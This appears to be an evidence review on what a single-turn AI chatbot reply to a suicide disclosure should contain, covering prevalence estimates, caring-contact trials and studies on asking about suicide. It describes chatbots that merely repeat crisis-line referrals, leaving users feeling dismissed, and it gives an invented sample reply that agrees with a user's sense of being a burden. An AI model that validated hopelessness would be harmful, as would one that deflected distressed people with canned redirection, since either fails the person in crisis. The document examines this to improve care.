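# What a single-turn AI reply to a crisis disclosure should contain

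## When someone tells an AI they are in crisis and it can answer once

A crisis disclosure is a message in which a person says or implies that they are suicidal, have harmed themselves or are in serious danger. People send these messages to general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One might read, "I can't stop thinking about ending my life, and I don't want to put this on my family." A single-turn reply is the chatbot's answer to that one message, judged on its own because there may be no further exchange. The reply may acknowledge what the person wrote, ask directly about suicide, express care, suggest a step towards safety, or point to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, where trained people answer by phone, text or chat. AI companies have not agreed on what an appropriate reply contains, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz,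 2026), a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with AI companies and clinicians.

The example reveals only that the writer has suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and is reluctant to tell their family. Almost everything else a helper would want to know is missing. The writer could be fourteen or seventy, and could be in Ohio, where the 988 crisis line works, or in a country where it doesn't. They may have had these thoughts for years, or they may intend to act within the hour. Someone in the next room might be able to help, or might be part of the danger. A product with user accounts may hold a stated age or notes from earlier chats, but users can misstate their age. Saltz and Leibowicz also point out that most AI systems have no access to a person's history of suicide attempts and self-harm, which is the strongest predictor of suicide.

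Even with a full history, the system could not reliably tell whether someone is in immediate danger. The primer cites an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. People also move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists the low predictive power of any risk assessment among the field's open problems. A single reply therefore has to suit both people who are in immediate danger and people who are not.

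The reluctance in the example is realistic. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most were already under a clinician's care, and the participants' most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. A reply that only urges such a person to talk to someone recommends what they were using AI to avoid.

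### What "single-turn" covers

The term covers three situations, and a reply that works in one can fail in another.

Some products can answer only once. For more than a decade, search engines have responded to crisis queries by showing a crisis number above the results, and the exchange ends there. A chatbot can do the same. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of Google's policy in early 2026, when Gemini's filters rate a prompt as probably about suicide or self-harm, Gemini redirects the person to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.

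In other cases the chatbot could continue the conversation, but the person leaves after reading one reply. Perhaps the reply felt canned, someone walked into the room, or the person got what they needed. The system cannot predict who will leave after one reply.

The third situation is a test in which a researcher sends a model one message and scores the reply. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm with scoring rules that clinicians wrote, contains 718 tasks. Of these, 299 are single-turn, and each is a complete exchange rather than a turn cut from a longer chat. Nobody is actually in crisis, and the test designer chose the limit of one reply.

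Whether the AI can reply again matters most for questions, because a question helps only if the person can answer it. In a continuing chat, a yes to "Are you in danger right now?" changes the next reply. In a product that answers once, the person can't reply, and the same space could hold an instruction that needs no answer, such as whom to call if the danger is immediate. When the person might stay or might leave, it is safer to include both the instruction and the question. In a test, the question can earn a point even though nobody will answer it.

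Testing only the first reply also misses how a chatbot responds when the user declines help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations and asked about the user's safety in 72.6%. The scripted user then declined the help, up to ten times. On average, the least persistent chatbot kept recommending help through 0.01 refusals, and the most persistent through 9.94. These chatbots would have looked almost identical if the test had only checked whether the first reply contained a referral. The researchers say it is an open question how persistent a chatbot should be, so these results show that the chatbots differ, not which ones are better. It would also be a mistake to overlook the first reply, because a chatbot that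 handles long conversations well but waits until its third message to give the crisis line won't get it to someone who leaves after the first.

### How many people make such disclosures

The most direct estimate comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Varadarajan and colleagues were still using the weekly figure in November 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the weekly share has held steady, about 1.35 million people a week have such conversations with ChatGPT.

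I would treat that as an order of magnitude.

OpenAI's estimate leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts and people who harm themselves without wanting to die, so crisis disclosures as a whole are probably more common. It may also include false alarms. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are real cases, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 135 real cases and about 100 people who had disclosed nothing, so roughly four in ten flags would be wrong. The company's estimates also count users and messages, so they don't show how many of these conversations ended after one reply.

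Prevalence estimates depend even more on the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% qualified when the definition required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough, a 23-fold difference. Both figures cover mental health in general, of which crisis is a small part.

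Surveys give much larger numbers because their questions are broader still. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that in November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, said they had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way. A similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found that 13.1% had asked for such advice.

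In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues found that 35.2% of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least weekly. The sample came from a commercial online panel and does not represent the country. Respondents with suicidal ideation in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for age, income, symptoms and other factors. These figures don't show how many people would turn to a chatbot about suicide. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (2026), Heo, McBride and colleagues described the rate of people intending to do so as unknown.

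### How trials measure whether a message helps

Trials are rarely large enough to measure an effect on deaths, the outcome everyone cares about most. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* cites a figure of about 49,000 suicide deaths in the United States in 2023, which is roughly 15 per 100,000 residents. Even a trial of only high-risk people would have to be very large. If 3.5% of them died over two years, in line with Litman's estimate, and a message cut that rate by a fifth, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

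Trials therefore count suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or use of services, which are more common than suicide deaths but only indirect measures of whether a message prevents them. For example, a message that leads more people to call a crisis line prevents harm only if the call helps them.

An invented trial illustrates how researchers report such results. They randomly assign 500 people who have disclosed a crisis to get a new message and another 500 to get the usual one. Within 30 days, 60 people who got the new message (12%) contact a crisis line, compared with 40 who got the usual one (8%).

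Relative risk is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, here 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Researchers use the word "risk" even when the outcome is welcome. For an unwelcome outcome, such as a suicide attempt, a relative risk below 1 means the treated group did better. The risk difference is one rate minus the other, here 4 percentage points. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the risk difference, or 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, so 25 people must receive the new message for one more of them to contact a crisis line.

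Relative risk on its own can make a tiny effect look large. If the rates had been 0.12% and 0.08%, the relative risk would still be 1.5, but the number needed to treat would be 2,500. Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. In the original example, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points, so the true number needed to treat could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to more than 300.

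Suppose 100 of the 500 people assigned to the new message closed the app before it appeared. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone randomized, including those 100, so the result stays at 12%. A researcher who dropped them might find 56 contacts among the remaining 400, or 14%, and report a relative risk of 1.75. But the people who stayed may have been readier to seek help from the start, and the comparison group was not filtered in the same way. The intention-to-treat result is also more useful for a single message, because a message can fail by going unread.

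### How close the evidence comes to one AI reply

The ideal trial would randomly assign people in crisis to different AI replies and follow what happened to them. Existing chatbot trials fall well short of that. Varadarajan and colleagues note that they report reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate conditions, but tend to exclude people at acute or high risk and to use specialized systems instead of general-purpose chatbots. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and it helps to order it by distance from the case of one automated reply. Distance is separate from quality: a large, careful trial of postcards can deserve more trust than a small, weak trial of automated texts, even though the postcards are further from the case. From nearest to furthest:

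1. Trials of automated messages to people in crisis. Software sends a short text at or near the moment of disclosure, and researchers count what people do next. One kind is the barrier reduction message, which answers a person's reason for not contacting a crisis line, such as fear that police will come. The timing and the lack of a human sender match an AI reply. The main difference is that people wrote and checked the text beforehand, whereas a chatbot composes a new one each time.

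2. Trials of repeated human contact. In a brief contact intervention, a service sends letters, postcards or texts, or makes calls, usually after hospital care and without formal therapy. Some of these are caring contacts, which express concern and ask for nothing in return. The wording can be as short as a chatbot's. But the person knows that a human service sent it, and more messages follow. If the benefit comes from the sender or the repetition, a single AI reply will not reproduce it.

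3. Trials of clinician-led sessions. Here a trained helper works with the person, for example to write a safety plan: a short list of warning signs, ways to cope, people and services to contact, and ways to make the surroundings safer. A reply can borrow an item from that list. It cannot borrow the conversation in which the two of them worked out which items would suit this person.

4. Ratings of AI replies by experts. These examine exactly the right object, the text that a model wrote in answer to a crisis message. They come last because no person in crisis receives the reply, so there is no outcome to measure. Varadarajan and colleagues write that no clinically grounded evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. Experts also disagree with one another: when clinicians judged replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they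 agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Ratings can still catch a reply that is dangerous, cold or missing a crisis line, and a developer can get them before release, when no trial result exists.

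## Acknowledging what was said and asking about suicide

The reply should first show that the system has read the message and takes it seriously. Writing that message can be hard. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a scoping review, covers thirteen studies in which people who had thought about or attempted suicide kept quiet out of shame, embarrassment and fear of judgment or rejection. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,074 adults who had had suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives, and about a quarter had not disclosed them. Some users may therefore be disclosing suicidal thoughts for the first time when they write to a chatbot.

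People who do speak up may not be looking for a solution yet. In *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, a qualitative study of suicidal crises, nine participants described telling someone about their suicidal thoughts. They mainly wanted attention for their situation and some relief, for example from feeling seen or reassured, and they tended to speak up while still weighing life against death. A reply that opens with a phone number skips the attention and relief they were looking for.

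### Naming, validating and agreeing

Take again the person who can't stop thinking about ending their life and doesn't want to put this on their family. A reply could open with any of these sentences, which I invented and no trial has tested:

- Naming the risk: "You're having thoughts of ending your life."
- Validating the feeling: "It sounds exhausting to carry this while trying to protect your family."
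- Agreeing with the hopeless conclusion: "You're right, telling them would only weigh them down."

Naming the risk shows the person that the system noticed the most important part of their message and that they can talk about it plainly. Validating an emotion means treating it as real and understandable without taking a position on whether the person's view of their situation is correct. Agreeing with someone who says they are a burden confirms that belief.

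Agreeing with a person's hopelessness sounds warm, which makes the harm easy to miss. People who disclose suicidal thoughts are often of two minds. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clinician who said that "people are often simultaneously contemplating suicide while contemplating getting help." Agreement strengthens their reasons for suicide. People in crisis also tend to exaggerate how much of a burden they are, and that belief keeps them away from relatives who might sit with them tonight. A helper in a longer conversation could come back to it, but a single-turn reply offers no later chance. The case against agreement rests on this reasoning rather than on a trial, because it would be unethical to assign people in crisis to hear their hopelessness confirmed.

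The reply can acknowledge the person's belief that telling their family would hurt them without arguing against it. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) summarize laboratory research on how listeners ease distress in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*. Effective listeners validate and comfort first, and challenge or reframe only after the worst distress has eased. A single reply may never reach that stage. A rebuttal such as "Your family would want to know" also asserts something the system can't know, since someone at home may be part of the danger. "It feels as though telling them would hurt them" is safer because it presents the belief as the person's feeling, without endorsing or disputing it.

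### How listeners' reactions relate to what people do next

In *An interpretive phenomenological inquiry of family and friend reactions to suicide disclosure*, Frey, Jan and Cerel interviewed 40 people who had survived a suicide attempt. When relatives or friends made stigmatizing remarks or dwelt on their own feelings, survivors took this to mean they were a burden. When people avoided the subject or monitored them excessively, survivors concluded that they had to hide suicidal behavior. A chatbot reply that changes the subject or gives only a crisis line number could come across as the same kind of avoidance.

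Bad reactions may also discourage people from asking for help again. The participants in *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people*, who had both depression and alcohol problems, mostly knew what help was available at the time of their attempt, but they were reluctant to turn to family and friends, partly because they had found them judgmental and unresponsive. *Recipients of Suicide-Related Disclosure*, a study of attempt survivors, suggests that disclosing may bring some net benefit however the listener responds, although a hurtful response can still do immediate harm.

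These findings are correlational and depend on memory. Someone who is doing badly may remember a reaction as colder than it was, and people whose friends respond well may have had better support all along. The findings also may not fully apply to AI replies, because rejection by a sister probably hurts more than a clumsy reply from software.

For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (Mishara and colleagues, 2007), observers silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US crisis centers and compared what helpers did with recommended practice. A companion analysis linked helpers' behavior to changes in callers during 1,431 crisis calls. In *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (2020), Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner report that callers' mood improved more when helpers were supportive and made good contact. Empathy, respect and a collaborative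 approach were associated with better outcome scores and fewer hang-ups. Active listening, such as restating what the caller had said, was not significantly associated with good outcomes, although Cox and colleagues note that an earlier study favored it. If this also holds for text, a reply that only paraphrases the message is not enough.

The monitoring also showed that trained helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6% of calls, they did not meet a minimum standard, for instance because they lacked empathy or respect, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide.

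This evidence is correlational too. It is easier to be warm towards a caller who is already calming down, so the caller's improvement could explain the helper's behavior. The same observers also rated the helper and the caller, and an observer who liked how a call was going may have scored both generously. Hoffberg and colleagues rated the research at high risk of bias. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) treats callers' own ratings as one measure of effectiveness. Using them would at least mean that the same observer no longer made both judgments.

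A randomized trial by Gould and colleagues comes closer to showing cause. Hoffberg and colleagues consider it the strongest evidence on what happens during calls. Crisis centers received a suicide intervention course at staggered times, and observers monitored 1,507 calls. Trained counselors more often explored callers' reasons for living and their ambivalence about dying. Their callers had 1.74 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). The trial tested a set of skills over a whole conversation, so it can't show what any one sentence contributed.

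Text chats are closer in form to an AI reply. Cox and colleagues coded 269 online crisis chats with suicidal adults, of which 202 ended with the crisis resolved (for example, with clearly less distress) and 67 did not. In the resolved chats, counselors moved from mostly listening to mostly problem solving. In the unresolved chats, they began the same shift but then went back towards listening, perhaps because clients were rejecting their suggestions. The openings did not differ detectably between the two groups. The first message may still matter, because the study only included chats that lasted at least 30 minutes and so left out anyone who quit soon after a bad one.

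### What people in crisis wanted from a chatbot

Ajmani and colleagues asked 53 American adults who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis to describe one memorable occasion. They recruited the respondents in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. They also interviewed 16 clinicians, researchers and advocates. Among the respondents, 70% were 35 or under, two-thirds were women, a third had household incomes below $30,000, and about two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

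Only four of the 53 said active suicidal ideation led them to the chatbot. More often they cited a conflict or loss involving someone close (40%), a worsening mental health condition (28%) or feeling overwhelmed by life (25%). A third feared that people would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend available at that moment, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One had nobody to turn to except the boyfriend she was having problems with.

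The most common use was venting, at 44%. Another 19% wanted advice and 11% wanted information, for example about symptoms. Most were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. A further 16% went to sleep, which the researchers count as a sign the crisis had eased.

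None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated that the chatbot offered little else and went to sleep without calling. Others described feeling dismissed. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that chatbots should prepare people to seek human help, for instance by helping them work out whom to contact and what to say, and should keep redirection as one option among several.

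I find the complaint about repetition convincing and the finding about helplines much less so. Even if a chatbot had referred all 53 people, zero calls would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the study doesn't report how many it did refer. Most respondents were not suicidal, so a suicide line may not have been what they needed. The sample is also limited to people who chose to tell a mental health charity about using AI, and it can't include anyone who died. The researchers asked for recollections, not transcripts, so we can't check what the chatbots wrote. Still, acknowledging the message before referring the person elsewhere addresses the complaint and adds only a sentence or two.

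### Whether asking about suicide causes it

The usual worry is that asking directly about suicide might put the idea into someone's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary care doctors, 23% of whom said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients for fear of encouraging suicidal thoughts.

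Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, tested whether asking about suicide causes distress or suicidal thoughts in 2,342 students at six New York State high schools. They randomly assigned classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, everyone took a second survey that included questions about suicidal thoughts. Of the students who had already seen the questions, 4.7% reported such thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.49). The groups did not differ in distress straight after the first survey or two days later. Students with symptoms of depression were less distressed if they had seen the questions, and students with a past suicide attempt were less suicidal if they had seen them.

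This is good evidence against a large harm, but it can't exclude a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, estimated from the P value, runs from about 1.5 percentage points lower to about 3 points higher.

A trial in British general practices had a similar result with adults. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) randomly assigned 443 patients with signs of depression to be asked about either suicidal thoughts or health and lifestyle. Ten to 14 days later, the patients asked about suicide had 0.88 times the other group's odds of thinking that life was not worth living (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.18).

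Some people can react badly even when the average reaction does not differ between groups. Harris and Goh, in *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, randomly assigned 259 people, some of them highly suicidal, to answer either an intensive set of questions about suicide and death or a quality of life questionnaire. Mood did not differ between the groups. Across both groups, 24% of participants had a marked negative reaction and 20% had a marked positive one. Depressive symptoms and perceived family support predicted who felt worse, but being suicidal did not.

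Several reviews have combined studies like these:

- Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers from 2001 to 2013, none with a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation. They suggest that talking about suicide may even reduce it. That goes further than their material allows, because some of the papers tested help and not questions, including telephone counseling and a school education program. They also report lower distress among Gould's students in general, when the trial found it only among depressed students.
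- DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm.
- Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal ideation, 0.13 of a standard deviation, with a larger fall in adolescents than in adults. The fall is a change from before to after. Some of it could have happened anyway, because people who start at a low point tend to improve.
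- Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, used the most suitable comparison, between people whom researchers asked and people whom they did not. Across eight studies they found no significant effect on distress, self-injury or suicidal thoughts and behavior. They still want more trials with a low risk of bias before calling the matter settled.

The reviews probably share many of the same studies, so they are not four independent confirmations.

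The newest study is also the closest in format to an automated message. Hennefield, Luking and colleagues (2026), in *Asking preadolescents about suicide*, sent screening questions by text or email to 192 children aged 8 to 12 for a year. Children with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior got them weekly and the others monthly. Suicidal thoughts did not significantly increase in either group. However, the study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked, and the result for the lower-risk children leaves some room for doubt. Their odds ratio for a positive answer as the survey weeks went on was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to the National Elf Service's summary for clinicians, *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*.

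Adults show a similar pattern when questioned more often. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, repeated questions over about four weeks did not make patients' suicidal thoughts more severe, though a few patients gave negative feedback. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter responding to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will die by suicide after answering such questions. That is true, but the possibility also remains if the participant is not asked.

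The worry that asking about suicide could plant the idea mostly doesn't apply to an explicit disclosure, because someone who has written that they are thinking of ending their life already has the idea. The trials matter more when the person only hints at it, as in "I just want everything to stop." *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* points out that patients may be ambivalent and disclose only part of what they are thinking, so asking plainly is a reasonable risk. The trials looked for harm and found none, but that doesn't show that asking helps, and any benefit has to come from what happens after the question.

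### Ending on a question that nobody may answer

In every trial of asking about suicide, researchers collected the answers, but a user may never answer a chatbot's question. Asking is already common practice, since most first replies in Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations included a question about safety.

The argument for ending on a question is that it invites the person to stay, and their answer could show whether the danger is immediate. Some questions can also help without being answered. One advocate whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed had designed an online quiz whose questions taught people about testing for sexually transmitted infections. Another suggested that a chatbot could ask whether the person has somewhere or someone to go to tomorrow for support. That question might lead a user to think of someone, even if they close the app without answering.

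The case against is strongest for the person in most danger. If the reply ends with "Are you going to act on this tonight?", someone whose honest answer is yes may leave without being told what to do in that case. A "no" typed to a chatbot is also weak reassurance, because it may be untrue. *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, by Hom, Stanley and colleagues, surveyed 306 undergraduates who had had suicidal thoughts, and the students' reports of how accurately they had answered such questions varied with who had asked.

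Asking "Are you thinking about suicide?" when someone has just said they are suggests that the system did not read their message. A string of questions feels like a form, and the National Elf Service cites research in which young people found risk assessment tools inflexible and potentially invalidating.

No trial has compared replies that end on a question with replies that don't, so what follows is judgment. If the product can't take another message, a question wrongly implies that someone will read the answer. The reply can turn the question into a conditional instruction instead, such as "If you think you might act on this tonight, call 988 now" for a user in the United States. If the conversation can continue, one question is enough. It should ask about something the message left unclear, usually whether the person might act soon, and the reply should say what to do if the answer is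 yes before asking it. Ending on the question then does little harm, because someone who leaves without answering has already read what to do.

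## What trials of short caring messages found

Besides acknowledging the disclosure and asking about danger, a reply can tell the person that they matter. The evidence for such messages begins with letters that Jerome Motto, a San Francisco psychiatrist, sent to former patients around 1970. According to The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, a commentary for clinicians, Motto got the idea partly from his military service in the Second World War, when letters had helped him feel remembered.

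### Motto's letters

Between 1969 and 1974, Motto's team interviewed 3,005 people admitted to nine psychiatric units in a depressive or suicidal state. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) followed the 843 who refused further care or dropped it within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 389 to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

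Each patient received letters from the staff member who had interviewed them in the hospital during a two-to-four-hour evaluation. The staff typed each letter individually and never repeated the wording. In a sample letter, the writer mentions that some time has passed since the patient's stay, adds "we hope things are going well for you," and says they would be glad to get a note if the patient wishes to send one. If a patient wrote back, the next letter answered their comments. The researchers avoided asking for any particular information or action. They sent letters monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for another four years, for a total of 24.

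The cumulative number of suicide deaths in each group was:

| Time since discharge | Letters (389 people) | No letters (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 years | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 5 years | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 15 years | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

At two years, the relative risk was about 0.51 and the number needed to treat was 58. Motto and Bostrom believe the letters protected people while they came often, and that this protection faded as the letters became less frequent and then stopped.

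The trial is famous because hardly any other intervention has reduced suicide deaths in a randomized trial, but the two-year result rests on a difference of nine deaths. Motto and Bostrom used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction, and got P = 0.043. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Over five years, the difference was not significant even with the one-tailed test.

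From the third year to the fifteenth, 18 people in the letter group died by suicide, compared with 10 in the other group. The letters may have delayed some deaths, or the early gap may have been partly luck. The groups are also more unequal in size than an even random split would usually produce. Motto and Bostrom counted patients in the letter group if there had been any contact with them, so it is unclear what happened to anyone the letters never reached.

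About a quarter of the letter group wrote back with something positive, such as "Just knowing someone cares means a lot." Eleven people asked for the letters to stop.

### Postcards and texts

In Australia, Gregory Carter and colleagues ran a trial called *Postcards from the EDge*, which enrolled people whom a hospital had treated for self-harm and sent half of them a series of postcards over about a year. Over five years, 94 of the 378 people in the postcard group (24.9%) harmed themselves again, compared with 107 of 394 (27.2%) in the comparison group. Chance could easily explain that difference. The number of repeat episodes differed much more, with 252 in the postcard group and 484 in the comparison group. Among people who harmed themselves again, that is an average of about 2.7 episodes each with postcards and 4.5 without.

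So the postcards may have done little to stop people from repeating at all, but they may have reduced how often the same people came back. That would be a real benefit, but the finding is fragile because a handful of people with dozens of episodes can swing the total if chance puts more of them in one group. Two later postcard trials also recorded fewer episodes, but in the New Zealand trial the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for initial differences between the groups.

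The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Military Continuity Project (MCP)* describes a trial that adapted Motto's idea to text messages. It enrolled 658 US soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide. Half received only standard care, and the other half also received 11 texts over a year, starting on the first day and including one on their birthday. The texts had no significant effect on the two main outcomes the researchers had chosen, which were current suicidal ideation and hospitalization or medical evacuation because of suicide risk. Suicide attempts, a secondary outcome, were less common in the group that received texts. Task & Purpose's *Yes, your supportive texts to your battle buddy actually help* reports that 21 of 233 people who received texts and completed the study attempted suicide (9.0%), compared with 34 of 228 who received only standard care (14.9%).

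Taken at face value, the result means that 17 people would need to receive the texts for one fewer to attempt suicide. I would discount such a remarkable effect for 11 texts, because a trial that measures many outcomes is likely to find a difference in one of them by chance, and because the researchers could not assess about 30% of participants at 12 months. Some of the contact was also two-way. Kerbrat, one of the researchers, told Task & Purpose that clinicians often had "a brief, positive exchange" with service members about how their day was going.

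Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, tested messages that were closer to an AI reply. Recipients knew the texts were automated and could not reply to them. The trial enrolled 804 people treated for self-harm at three Sydney hospitals. Of these, 373 received nine texts over a year on top of usual care, and 431 received usual care alone. The texts addressed people by name, expressed concern, and encouraged them to phone a crisis team or helpline if they needed to.

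The results resembled Carter's. Over two years, the rate of repeat episodes was 22% lower in the text group (95% confidence interval 9% to 34% lower), but almost the same share of people repeated at least once, 24.1% with texts and 25.3% without. The texts did not delay the first repeat either. Four people died by suicide, all in the comparison group, which would happen about 8% of the time if the texts made no difference.

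The trial's design weakens these findings because only people assigned to the texts had to give consent, and the researchers excluded those who declined. The text group therefore contained only people willing to receive a year of messages. An unplanned analysis found that the texts helped women but made no detectable difference to men. Stevens and colleagues also cite a trial of caring emails to US veterans that found no reduction in suicide attempts or hospital admissions.

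### The pooled results

Four meta-analyses have combined results from trials of brief contacts or other brief interventions. Stevens and colleagues summarize two of them. The first, from 2015, pooled 12 trials of letters, postcards, phone calls and crisis cards, which tell patients how to get help quickly. The second, from 2020, covered 14 studies with 4,270 patients. These studies tested brief interventions, including safety planning, in emergency departments and similar settings. Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, included only interventions modeled on Motto's and found six trials with 6,218 participants. In the largest review, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) found 36 trials in adults who had attempted suicide and pooled 33 of them.

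Most of these results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. As with relative risk, a value below 1 favors the treated group. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Suicide deaths | People who attempted suicide or harmed themselves again | Repeat episodes per person |
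|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, letters, cards and calls | Odds ratio 0.58 (0.24 to 1.38) | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.74 to 1.04) for either | Rate ratio 0.66 (0.54 to 0.80) |
| 2020, acute care settings | Not pooled | Odds ratio 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) for attempts | Not pooled |
| Skopp and colleagues, caring contacts | Inconclusive at one year | Fewer attempts at one year | Not pooled |
| Homan and colleagues, after an attempt | Not pooled | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) for attempts, 0.66 (0.22 to 1.97) for self-harm | Not pooled |

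None of the reviews establishes that brief contact prevents deaths. The reduction in attempts is better supported, though its size is uncertain. If 15% of people would otherwise attempt suicide again, Homan and colleagues' odds ratio of 0.72 would bring that down to about 11%. At that rate, 27 people would need to be treated to prevent one from attempting again, with a plausible range from 16 to about 156. The University of Zurich's press release for the review, *Brief Interventions Reduce Risk of Renewed Suicide Attempt*, reports that people were 28% less likely to attempt suicide again, but this treats the odds ratio as a relative risk. With a starting rate of 15%, the reduction is closer to 25%.

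Homan and colleagues also graded the certainty of the evidence. In their abstract, they rate it moderate for repeat attempts, low for suicidal ideation, and very low for self-harm and for getting people into mental health care. But in their results section, they rate it low or very low for every outcome. The lower grade for attempts seems fairer to me. When they adjusted for small trials that may have gone unpublished, the odds ratio moved to 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.15, though they doubted that the adjustment was reliable for such varied trials.

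### Why the reviews differ

Most of the disagreement comes from what each review counted as brief. Of the 36 trials in Homan and colleagues' review, 17 tested short courses of psychotherapy, which averaged about five sessions of 80 minutes. Eleven tested contact at a distance, such as letters and calls, but the researchers give no separate estimate of how those affected repeat attempts. The review doesn't include Motto's letters, Carter's postcards, the military texts or the Sydney texts. Its result therefore doesn't show what a caring message does. The 2020 review has a similar problem because it includes safety planning sessions with a clinician, which involve much more than a message.

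The results also depend on which outcome is counted. The Australian trials show little effect on the number of people who repeat, but a clear drop in the number of episodes. The 2015 review counted both and found the same pattern, though its estimate for episodes comes from only three postcard trials, including the one from New Zealand.

A single trial can change the overall result for deaths. The 2015 review included a trial in five low- and middle-income countries in which 2 of 872 people died by suicide after an hour-long session and nine follow-up contacts, compared with 18 of 827 who received usual care. Without that trial, the combined death rates were 2.2% in the treated groups and 2.4% in the comparison groups.

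Usual care also varies from place to place. In high-income countries alone, the 2015 review's odds ratio for any repeat self-harm or attempt was 0.95 (0.80 to 1.12), which is so close to 1 that the messages may have added almost nothing. A postcard has less to add when a hospital already phones patients after discharge. Many people who write to a chatbot have no such follow-up, so a message could be more valuable to them, but these trials didn't test that.

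### Why a short message might help

Motto and Bostrom's explanation was that regular contact from someone concerned would make an isolated person feel connected to something outside themselves. The patients' thanks fit that idea, but they came from a minority, and the researchers did not report any measure of connection.

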